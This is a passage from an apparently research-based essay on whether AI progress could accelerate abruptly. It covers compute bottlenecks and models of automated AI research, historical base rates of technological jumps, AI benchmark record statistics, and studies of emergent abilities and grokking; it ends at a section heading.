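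Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. With total research compute as the input, they obtained 2.58, which would mean that labour can readily replace compute. With experiments at the scale of frontier models as the input, they obtained −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour cannot replace compute at all. Data from the same four companies therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on how large an experiment has to be to be informative.

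Eth and Davidson think the loop could continue despite this obstacle, because better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If the compute needed for a useful experiment falls as fast as the AI workforce grows, E rises along with L even without more chips. This works if small experiments are informative. But if researchers can trust only tests on the largest models, and those models keep using all the available hardware, the number of useful tests stays the same.

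Some evidence suggests that scale does matter. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose results Tadepalli uses, retrained older language-model designs with and without individual innovations. They accounted for a gain in efficiency of about 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023. Innovations whose benefit grows with scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and the rest contributed a factor of only 2.6. Cunningham and colleagues show how dependence on scale could limit progress, using an extreme formula in which capability equals min(A, T) · T and T is training computation. Better algorithms raise A, but this helps only until A reaches T. If T is fixed, capability cannot exceed T², however good the automated researchers are.

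But past researchers may have found methods that suit large scales because they knew more chips were coming. If hardware had been fixed, they would have had reason to seek methods that make the most of small training runs, as many university laboratories do. We can't tell from the historical record what such a search would find, because no leading developer has had to try it.

### Slow tasks, training runs and physical tests

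AI is likely to speed up some parts of its own development much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues show how this can produce a "growth spurt", an acceleration that starts and then stops. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use one unit of computation, and that AI cuts the second to a hundredth of a unit. The total falls from 2 units to 1.01, so overall efficiency almost doubles. Further improvements to the second process then barely reduce the total until AI can improve the first. Other gains have a fixed limit. If software already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, further research can at most double its speed.

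An experiment on NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible, shows a similar pattern. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI agents found the first optimisations cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns on spending for human labour held up for longer. The experiment covered one task and measured the agents in a single run, so it shows that agents can run out of improvements quickly, but not how common this is.

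Training also takes time. If a new model takes three months to train, the loop can complete only four cycles a year. With a tenfold gain in training efficiency, a developer could train the same model in nine days, a much better one in three months, or something in between. Eth and Davidson expect training time to slow an explosion, but they think it plausible that developers would shorten training runs enough for progress to keep accelerating.

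Physical testing limits what an acceleration could achieve outside software. A computer can check a mathematical proof or a piece of code within seconds, while a new drug or engine has to go through trials whose length depends little on software. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Narrow capabilities could accelerate alone, in which case software efficiency would rise steeply while medicine or manufacturing progressed at a much more ordinary pace, at least until some discovery carried over to them.

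However, the amount of hardware will not stay fixed, because more capable AI earns more revenue and attracts more investment, which pays for more chips. This loop runs more slowly than the software loop but adds to its effect, so software progress that would not accelerate by itself could still accelerate with new hardware.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, notes that frictions usually turn hyperbolic growth into an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. The report considers it unknown at what point this would happen in automated AI research. If the curve levelled off only after a thousandfold gain, people living through its first half would still see growth accelerate sharply.

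### Capability and efficiency in Tadepalli's model

Most models of the loop treat research labour as a single quantity, which implies that enough copies of a weak AI could replace any strong researcher. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, finds this implausible, arguing that no number of first-year computer science students would do the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

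Tadepalli's model divides AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency, the amount of research that a unit of computing power yields on those tasks. In the model, the numbers of human researchers and chips stay fixed, and the tasks complement one another, so doing more of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of another.

If AI becomes more efficient but not more capable, the tasks that only people can do limit how much total research can increase. Suppose that AI can perform half of the tasks, and take Tadepalli's central value for how well tasks substitute for one another (0.61). Even an unlimited supply of AI labour would then raise total research only about sixfold, because people could concentrate on the other half of the tasks but would still have to do all of it. If AI could perform 90 per cent of the tasks, the limit would be about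 370-fold.

Improvements in capability alone can't sustain an explosion, because they don't increase the amount of labour that the available chips can supply. If those chips can supply the labour of 1,000 researchers and a company employs 100 people, total effort can't exceed that of 1,100 researchers, even if AI learns to do every task. Each newly automated task leaves less computing power for the others. A sustained explosion therefore requires returns above 1 on both capability and efficiency, and the lower of the two returns determines how growth develops in the long run.

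Tadepalli estimated returns of 1.07 for efficiency by dividing its annual growth rate, 0.92, by the growth rate of research staff, 0.86. The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to the fall in the computation needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance, because that determines how many AI researchers a given set of chips can support.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead combined METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, with the distribution of task lengths in METR's test suite. On this basis, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. After removing the part of the trend due to growing computing power, Tadepalli obtained capability returns of 3.45, so efficiency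 is more likely to be the bottleneck.

All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with six values drawn from ranges based on published evidence:

| Outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1, so progress accelerates | 49% |
| Only capability returns above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency returns above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

Knowing the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the variance in whether a simulation accelerates, while knowing the other five inputs together would remove 24 per cent. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress accelerated, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

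Tadepalli warns against reading 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on how the modeller sets the ranges and weights. The central estimate is so close to the threshold that small changes in these choices can change the result. For example, Tadepalli's upper value for the growth of research inputs, 1.15, includes computing power for experiments as well as staff. Using it in place of 0.86 lowers the efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.8, while using only the estimate based on running costs, 1.17, raises them to 1.36.

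The capability estimate is high but based on limited data. The distribution of long tasks comes from the 15 tasks in the sample that took people more than four hours, none of which took more than 18.5 hours. The model's omissions could bias the result in either direction. It leaves out computing power for experiments, which may be the most serious bottleneck, but it also never allows full automation and counts superhuman judgement about which research to pursue only as a gain in efficiency.

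### How strong the loop is now

Tadepalli's condition concerns where progress would eventually lead if past trends in the two margins continued. Cunningham and eight other economists instead estimated whether the loop can sustain itself at its present strength. They asked how much one extra point on the ECI would have to add to research productivity for this to happen.

The calculation starts from the fact that models trained with more computation score higher on the ECI. The pattern implies that one more point requires roughly 15 per cent more effective compute. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both about tripled each year, so r is 1, and 15 per cent more efficiency requires 15 per cent more research effort. Each extra point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15 per cent to supply the additional effort needed for the next one.

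To estimate the actual figure, they compared two models from the AI company Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which would give the loop roughly 60 per cent of the strength it needs to reach the threshold. Reaching it would have required a gain of about tenfold over the same 16 points.

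This result also depends heavily on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress as high as tenfold a year. If that figure were right and research inputs still tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to 7 per cent a point, below the 9 per cent they calculated. But the 9 per cent is probably too high, since it comes from engineers' own impressions and coding is only part of research. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over 16 points would be about 4 per cent a point, well below either threshold.

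The average over 16 points may also hide a rise. Cunningham and colleagues expect later points to add more to research than earlier ones, just as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 added more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. A loop that is too weak today could therefore become strong enough later, so their finding does not contradict Tadepalli's. Two of the nine, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, wrote in a note published by METR (2026) that they did not find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They described their calibration as very loose.

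### A condition without a date

Such models are most useful for showing what an acceleration would require and which measurements matter most. They can't predict when it would happen, even with an exact value of r. In the basic equation, with growth starting at 1 per year, the accelerating curve reaches infinity after 1/(λ − β) years. An r of 1.4 gives 5 years if λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, but 25 years if λ is 0.14 and β is 0.1. Data from periods of steady growth can determine only the ratio of the two exponents, so they can't distinguish between these cases. The starting date is also uncertain because it depends on when AI becomes able to take over the research.

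The estimates also come from a period when people did most of the work and the stock of chips kept growing. An explosion on fixed hardware would involve a workforce of AI systems that might double within weeks, and no data exist for those conditions. λ could be lower than it is for people if millions of copies of one model all pursue the same ideas, or higher if they coordinate better than any human organisation.

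A low probability of acceleration would need stronger evidence than this, such as a reliable estimate of r well below 1 or proof that labour cannot replace computing power for experiments. Progress is also smooth in these equations, so they leave out the kind of breakthrough Byrnes expects, which would suddenly raise A or change λ and β.

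## How often past technologies and AI records jumped

Ships, bridges and explosives have a much longer history than AI, with some enormous jumps. If jumps are common in technology, a forecaster should take the possibility of one in AI seriously even without a theory of how it would happen. The frequency of past jumps gives a base rate, a starting estimate of how likely a jump in AI is, which evidence about AI itself can then raise or lower. AI Impacts spent several years collecting past cases, and Grace (2020) reported the main results in *Discontinuous progress in history*.

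### Ten jumps of more than a century

The researchers began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. As AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains, these came from friends, from questions on Facebook and Quora, from a bounty, and from image searches for abrupt-looking graphs. For each technology they took up, they looked for historical data on something it should have affected. For the cotton gin, a machine that removes seeds from cotton, they used the weight of cotton that one worker could clean in a day. They ended up with 21 case studies and 38 trends. (Grace gives 37 trends at the start of her article and 38 in its summary. The full results use 38.)

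At each data point, the researchers asked what the record up to then would have led someone to expect. They treated earlier progress as a straight line or an exponential, and calculated its average rate between two earlier points. If progress seemed to have sped up, they waited for a second fast point before starting a new trend, so that a single freak record would not change the forecast. They then converted each advance into years of earlier progress, and one of them judged whether it clearly departed from the trend. Ten events passed that judgement and were worth more than a century:

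| Year | Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | about 8,500 |
| 1858 | Steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | about 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude reached | 227 |
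| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of bridge span | about 130 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental missile | Speed of delivering a weapon | about 500 |
| 1987 | Superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

About a third of the trends (32 per cent) had at least one jump of this kind. The average trend had about a 0.1 per cent chance of one in any given year, but such jumps made up 14 per cent of a trend's total progress on average. Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

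The yearly rate depends on how one averages. When AI Impacts pooled all the years in the data, discontinuities of any size occurred at a rate of only about 0.02 per cent a year, largely because some trends begin with thousands of years of very sparse records. If one counts data points instead of years, 1.4 per cent of new points were large, clear jumps.

### How three of the jumps happened

Engineers rate an explosive by its relative effectiveness, the weight of TNT needed to do the same job as one unit of the explosive. Early gunpowder scored about 0.5, and the best chemical explosive of 1942 scored slightly under 2, so effectiveness doubled about once every 600 years. Fat Man, the atomic bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, scored about 4,500. At the old rate, those eleven further doublings would have taken nearly 7,000 years.

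This jump had several causes. Nuclear fission was a newly discovered energy source, a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, and the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* attributes the size of the jump mainly to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, rather than directly to the chain reaction. This weakens the comparison with Yudkowsky's reactor, where the sudden change comes from crossing a threshold.

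According to AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, even physicists generally thought nuclear weapons were impossible until a few years before their use. High cost does not explain the delay. According to AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, the United States started the project almost as soon as it realised that a bomb was feasible, rather than saving up for it over many years. The bomb was therefore already worth building when people discovered that they could build it. Christiano's argument about earlier investors fails in such a case, because people cannot invest in a weaker version of something they don't know is possible.

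The first non-stop transatlantic flight required no comparable discovery. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest liners averaged in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But early aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet, and the crossing was more than 1,600 miles. Aircraft became faster for 16 years without affecting the transatlantic speed record. All those gains entered the record at once in 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in a modified bomber at an average of 106 knots, compared with 26 for the best liner.

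Someone watching the speed and range of aircraft could have predicted this jump. Grace makes the same point about the intercontinental missile. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it can reach another continent only if it starts at a very high speed. Rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes, and once their range was long enough, the record was bound to jump. The time needed to send a weapon from Moscow to New York fell from about 14 hours to 24 minutes.

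The third case concerns superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance below a certain temperature. After their discovery in 1911, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducted rose by about 0.41 kelvin a year. Physicists took a theory from 1957 to mean that this record could not go much above 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that limit, which was theoretically surprising but only modestly ahead of the trend. The next year, a related ceramic superconducted above 90 kelvin, a gain equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate.

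The jump began a faster trend. Other ceramics of the same family raised the record to about 125 kelvin by 1988, and AI Impacts puts the new rate of progress at 5.7 kelvin a year, 14 times the old one. The theoretical limit that the jump broke had stood for almost thirty years, so a theoretical limit on AI progress would need strong support before anyone relied on it.

### Faster progress after a jump

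Jumps often coincided with changes in a trend's pace. Of the 38 trends Grace studied, 20 had a discontinuity of ten years or more, and 14 of those changed pace sharply at such a discontinuity. Only one other trend changed pace sharply.

Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it is right, a sudden jump in AI would be a reason to expect unusually fast progress afterwards. A forecast that assumed a return to the earlier rate of progress would then probably be too low.

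Jumps and faster progress do not always go together. Nobody built anything taller than the tallest pyramid for nearly 4,000 years, and about forty years passed before anyone built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*. Both were exceptionally large projects that gave later builders little to improve on. Around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, the growth of the land speed record went from 1.8 to 164 miles an hour per year, one of the sharpest accelerations in the data. A search for jumps alone would have missed it, because no single car was ten years ahead of the average pace over the whole record.

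### What the sample can support

The most serious objection to the 32 per cent figure is that people suggested these technologies because they seemed to have jumped. AI Impacts acknowledges this and calls its result a loose upper bound on the frequency of jumps in similar trends. The researchers may have missed some jumps because some trends covered only a short period, but the way the technologies were selected probably affects the figure more.

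Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, which was not compiled with jumps in mind. He judged whether each one had jumped, mostly by reading its encyclopedia entry. He thought that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big, or 24 per cent of the 50 technologies. He assumed that a third of those 12 would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which gives 4 in 50, or 8 per cent.

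The assumption of a third has some support. AI Impacts had studied eight of the technologies on Sempere's list, seven of which he considered plausibly big jumps, and had found clear jumps of more than a century in three. If three in seven of his 12 big cases were clear jumps, the share would be about 10 per cent. Sempere also guessed that a technology prone to jumps has about a 1 per cent chance of one each year, which brings the overall rate back to about 0.1 per cent a year. For AI, he raised his estimates to a 30 per cent chance that the field is ever subject to such a jump and, if it is, a 2 per cent chance each year. He admitted having no principled basis for the adjustment.

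Another objection is that the choice of measure can create or remove a jump. AI Impacts found its jump of 2,085 years by timing a 140-character message. But the transatlantic telegraph of 1858 took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have delivered a message of more than about 1,400 words sooner. Total transatlantic cable capacity, measured from 1956 onwards, grew fairly smoothly.

Nuclear weapons were not clearly a jump in cost-effectiveness either. An additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 dollars, while TNT cost about $10,400 a ton. The comparison is rough because the TNT price excludes the other parts of a conventional bomb, but it gives no sign of a sudden drop in the cost of explosive energy. AI Impacts suggests that progress may be smoothest on the measures people care about most, since they search hardest for improvements there. Critics have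 replied that anyone who looks long enough will find some smooth measure behind any event. Knowing that the price of explosive energy was steady would not have helped a country prepare for the atomic bomb.

Still, the 38 trends give the suggestion some support. Sixteen of them measured a feature that was not the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship, and these averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Six trends came close to measuring what a product was for, and none of those contained a jump of a century or more. Speeds rose in small steps for about eighty years while shipping lines competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest liner across the Atlantic. AI Impacts takes this as weak evidence that jumps are more common on measures that get less attention.

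AI developers compete hard on general capability, so by this reasoning a broad index of capability should jump less often than the average trend. This reasoning doesn't apply to a skill that no developer is trying to improve.

### AlexNet and chess

Only two of the 38 trends concern AI. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, programs competed to label photographs, and the success of a neural network called AlexNet persuaded many researchers to adopt deep learning. By AI Impacts' measure, AlexNet's error rate was just a few years ahead of the trend, though even that figure is uncertain because the trend covered only two years.

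Chess has a better record. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rated the best programs from 1984 to 2018, and no program was ten years ahead of the trend. Grace found the curve so smooth that a 2008 point four years ahead of the trend stood out to her.

Two trends without a jump are too few to establish that AI progress is smooth. If a share p of AI trends contain a jump, the chance that two randomly chosen ones contain none is (1 − p)², which stays above the usual 5 per cent threshold until p reaches about 78 per cent. At that threshold, the two cases are compatible with jumps in more than three quarters of AI trends.

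The study's only two AI trends, chess and image labelling, are also smooth only by a standard set for technologies such as ships and bridges. The four-year gain in chess is twice the threshold that Greenblatt used for a sudden jump in AI overall, and AlexNet may have passed that threshold too. Each trend therefore contains a jump of roughly the size that would worry people today, although a jump in chess or image labelling is much less important than an equal jump in general capability.

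### The size of record improvements

Erdil and Sevilla (2023) studied a larger set of AI records in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*. They began with speedrunning, in which people try to finish a computer game as fast as possible. The best-documented games have long lists of world records, while few AI benchmarks had more than a dozen. Across 1,731 records in 25 speedrunning categories, improvements shrank in a regular way as records accumulated. Erdil and Sevilla then applied a similar model to 1,552 record improvements on 435 AI benchmarks, using results up to November 2021.

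The model converts each error rate into log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of wrong answers to right ones. This makes a fall in error from 2 to 1 per cent comparable with one from 50 to about 33 per cent. If D is the size of improvement number t, then

log D = α + β · log t + ε

Here α sets the size of a benchmark's first improvement, β describes how quickly later improvements shrink, and ε is random scatter. Each benchmark has its own α, but the model estimates them together, so benchmarks with long records help estimate α for those with short ones. For AI, β was about −0.57, which makes a typical tenth improvement about a quarter as large as the first.

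The scatter determines how often a sudden gain should occur. Its standard deviation was about 1 on the logarithmic scale, so 95 per cent of improvements should fall between roughly one seventh of the typical size and seven times that size. Erdil and Sevilla estimate that about one improvement in fifty should be ten times as large as recent ones. If a benchmark's error rate is 20 per cent and the typical improvement is 0.135 in log-odds, a typical improvement would lower the error rate to about 18 per cent, and one ten times as large would lower it to about 6 per cent.

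Erdil and Sevilla tested the model by hiding the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks and predicting it from the earlier ones. The average error was 10.6 per cent, compared with 16.9 per cent for a forecast of no improvement. About 2 per cent of the predictions were wrong by a factor of seven or more, as the model implied. They concluded that sudden large improvements are infrequent but cannot be ruled out.

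However, no benchmark in the data had more than 13 improvements, so the figure of one in fifty comes from pooling many short histories. The estimate also covers only single large steps. It leaves out lasting changes in the rate of improvement, such as the acceleration that often followed jumps in AI Impacts' data. A few speedrunning records had suddenly begun to fall faster, but there were too few such cases to model.

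Later reviews reached much the same conclusion without adding a comparable set of records. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) accepts that statistical models of benchmarks make sudden large gains look unlikely, but calls the evidence "highly limited". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers the evidence for approximately continuous progress fairly robust, and finds that very large jumps appear rare and that general capabilities tend not to jump. It still advises caution because no theory excludes a jump.

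A smooth benchmark record may partly reflect gaps and noise in the tests. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) proves that a benchmark can miss a large improvement if the improvement affects only a range of difficulty in which the benchmark has no questions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measured how long a statistical method took to detect a sudden change in artificial scores, where progress became two, four or eight times as fast. Raising the noise in the scores from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

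### From base rates to AI

At 0.1 per cent a year, a single trend has about a 1 per cent chance of a century-sized jump within ten years. The pooled rate of 0.02 per cent a year, which counts discontinuities of every size, gives a chance of no more than 0.2 per cent. Both figures are low, even though they come from a sample that favours jumps.

But AI has many abilities that could matter separately, such as hacking, persuasion and biological design. If thirty independent trends each had a 0.1 per cent chance of a jump each year, the chance of at least one jump in ten years would be 1 − 0.999^300, or 26 per cent. Trends in AI are far from independent, since one new method can improve many skills at once. That lowers the chance of any jump below 26 per cent, but also means a jump would probably affect several abilities together.

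The choice between counting years and counting data points matters even more. AI developers set records several times a year, whereas centuries could pass between records for the tallest building. If 1.4 per cent of new records were century-sized jumps, the chance of at least one in forty records would be 43 per cent. That figure can't be applied directly to AI, because frequent records leave less time for progress to build up between them. Still, the same historical data can yield a negligible probability or a large one, depending on whether the forecaster counts years or data points.

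These rates are also all for jumps far larger than AI would need to cause trouble. AI Impacts' data can't show how often jumps of one or two years' progress happen, because most historical records are too noisy to reveal them.

Erdil and Sevilla's model is closer to the right scale. Suppose that an index rises by 15 points a year in six record-setting steps of 2.5 points. A step ten times the usual size would be 25 points and would put the new record holder 1.5 years ahead of trend. If one step in fifty were that large, such a jump would happen about once every eight years, with about a 70 per cent chance of at least one in a decade. This is probably too high for a broad index, because lucky results on single benchmarks largely cancel out when an index combines many of them. A breakthrough that improved results on every benchmark at once would not cancel out, but the records contain too few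 of these to estimate how often they happen.

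## Training experiments in which abilities appear abruptly

Training experiments can show what happens inside an AI system when it gains an ability, whereas historical records show only how often technologies jumped. Researchers train the same kind of model at many sizes, or save copies of one model at many points in its training, and test each one for particular abilities.

A language model trains by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. For each prediction, the training loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11. The average loss falls along a smooth curve as developers use more computation, and researchers have followed such curves across more than seven orders of magnitude.

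That average covers spelling, grammar, facts, arithmetic and everything else in the text. Multiplication is a tiny part of it, so a model could suddenly learn to multiply without visibly changing the average. Alternatively, the model might improve at multiplication as smoothly as the average, but score zero on the test until it gets nearly every digit right. Smooth improvement is much easier to forecast than a sudden jump in the ability itself, even when the test scores hide it.

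### What the 2022 study plotted

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected results on eight tasks from the GPT-3, LaMDA, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM model families. The models attempted each task with at most a few worked examples in the prompt and no further training. The researchers plotted each model's score against the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

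On sums with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and about 2 × 10²² training operations. LaMDA models also scored close to zero until they reached 68 billion parameters and about 10²³ operations. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

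GPT-3 failed one test of word meaning at every size, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be to blame. But PaLM, which had the same broad design, later passed the test at 540 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models, and that further scaling might produce more of them.

### All-or-nothing scoring

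The main reply came from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that the way researchers scored the answers created most of the sharpness. Suppose that a task has L steps, that a model gets each step right with probability p, and that the scorer gives credit only if every step is right. If errors are independent, then

success rate = p^L

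For a task of 20 steps, the numbers are as follows:

| Accuracy per step | Loss per step | Average steps right | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 16 | 1.2% |
| 0.85 | 0.16 | 17 | 3.9% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 18 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 19.8 | 82% |

As accuracy per step on a 20-step task rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the average number of correct steps rises only from 16 to 19, but success on the whole task rises from about 1 per cent to 36 per cent. A short test makes this rise look more abrupt, because a model with a true success rate of 1 per cent has a 37 per cent chance of scoring zero on 100 questions and would seem to lack the ability entirely.

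Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether abrupt jumps depend on how answers are scored, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition on four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. Accuracy jumped as the models got larger, but the jump disappeared when the same answers were scored by how many tokens were wrong. When they added more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

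Wei and colleagues had already noticed that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the probability that small models assigned to the right answer rose steadily with scale while their scores stayed near chance.

### Tasks that need every step

Schaeffer's explanation doesn't settle the matter, because users often need every step to be right. A program with one wrong command may not run, and a proof with one false step is invalid. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the measure that matters in practice may be all-or-nothing. In the 20-step example, an employer would find the model useless at 0.80 and could start to use it at 0.95, so the practical effect would be abrupt even though the model had improved gradually.

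An evaluator who measured accuracy on single steps could have predicted this jump, so the scoring explanation weakens the claim that such jumps are unpredictable. But the formula is only a rough guide to long tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors aren't independent. If errors cluster in a few attempts, more attempts succeed completely than p^L implies. A model that learns to notice and correct its own mistakes also improves more on long tasks than its single-step accuracy would suggest.

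Some jumps still appear when scoring is continuous. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested saved copies of models on MMLU and a similar exam, C-Eval, and measured the probability each copy gave to the correct answer. Performance improved only after training loss fell below a threshold. Snell and colleagues also found a jump on MMLU with a continuous score. Because an MMLU answer is a single choice, multiplying the probabilities of many steps can't explain the result. However, much of the jump seems to come from models learning to reply in the multiple-choice format. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

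### Delayed generalisation

Stronger evidence of abrupt change comes from experiments that follow one model through training. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks on small sets of computer-generated problems, such as modular arithmetic, which works like a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour dial. In some of the experiments, a network memorised all its training examples but did no better than chance on new ones, then reached perfect accuracy on new ones after much more training. This took longer with smaller datasets.

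This delayed generalisation, known as grokking, shows that a network can learn a general method long after its score on the training examples has stopped improving. It may not be typical of large models, though. *Omnigrok* (2022) reproduced it with handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was weaker and needed a slightly unusual set-up.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict the change from 466 such training runs. A forecast that combined several signals from inside the network gave a median warning of 10,400 training steps, or 60 per cent of the delay. The forecast failed when changes to the training method shifted the timing. These changes disrupted the signals that had prevented false alarms. A monitor tuned on one training method could therefore fail to give warning when a developer adopts another, which is when a breakthrough would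 be most likely. Howe's results come from a single-author preprint and need independent checks.

### Circuits that copy from context

Language models also abruptly learn to continue patterns from earlier in a text. If "Mrs Dalloway" occurs on one page and "Mrs" on the next, a model with this ability predicts "Dalloway". The ability relies on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier tokens influence each prediction. Some heads learn to take information from the previous token, and others learn to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next.

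Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied how these circuits form in Pythia, a set of public models with copies saved throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten models of each size trained from different random starting weights. For each model, they looked for the first saved copy that completed a repeated sequence correctly. Some of the smaller models never did, but all ten did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models learned to do it earlier on average.

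The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then jumped between two consecutive saved copies of the model, at most 1,000 steps apart in a training run of 143,000. At the same time, several attention heads changed from spreading their attention almost evenly to following the patterns needed for copying. Probability is a continuous measure, so an all-or-nothing score can't have caused this jump.

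Baherwani and colleagues then took the attention patterns from the copy just after the jump and imposed them on the copy just before it. Changing 16 heads gave the earlier copy most of the missing ability. The rest of the network was evidently almost ready, and the earlier copy mainly lacked the right attention patterns. This resembles the missing-part argument for a jump in AI, although here the missing part affected one narrow skill.

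### Forecasts from precursors and fine-tuning

Howe also tested whether one part of the copying circuit could warn that the whole circuit was about to form. He trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, using identical settings but different random starting weights. The copying ability appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 steps. In every run, the attention head that attends to the previous token formed before the copying ability appeared, by a median of 975 steps. Training loss gave only 50 steps' warning, even with the best threshold chosen in hindsight.

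Howe used 15 of the runs to set a forecast window 300 steps wide, and the ability appeared within the window in all of the other 15. The same rule succeeded in all ten new runs with a wider model and in nine of ten with a new language. He then designed a language in which looking at the previous token was useful for a reason other than copying. The warning sign appeared in all ten runs where the copying ability could not form. Requiring a second sign removed these false alarms, but the method works only if someone already knows both the ability and its precursors.

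Snell and colleagues used a method that doesn't require knowledge of the circuit. They fine-tuned models, training them further on examples of one task, and the ability appeared in weaker models than usual. The more examples they used, the earlier it appeared. They fitted a curve to this shift and extended it back to almost no examples to estimate when the ability would appear without fine-tuning.

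They fitted the curve to saved copies of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tasks, the predicted training loss at which the ability would appear was within 0.1 of the true value. An error of 0.1 in the loss corresponds to an error of about 10 per cent in the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token.

Snell and colleagues could predict the ability from models trained with 4.3 times less computation on MMLU and 3.9 times less on school mathematics problems, but only 2.3 times less on judging grammar and 1.9 times less on common-sense questions. If the computation used for leading models grows fourfold a year, these gaps would give from less than six months to about a year of warning. They also forecast that Llama 2, a family of models from Meta, would begin to solve a hard set of programming problems at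 about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this forecast, because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion parameters.

### Luck between identical runs

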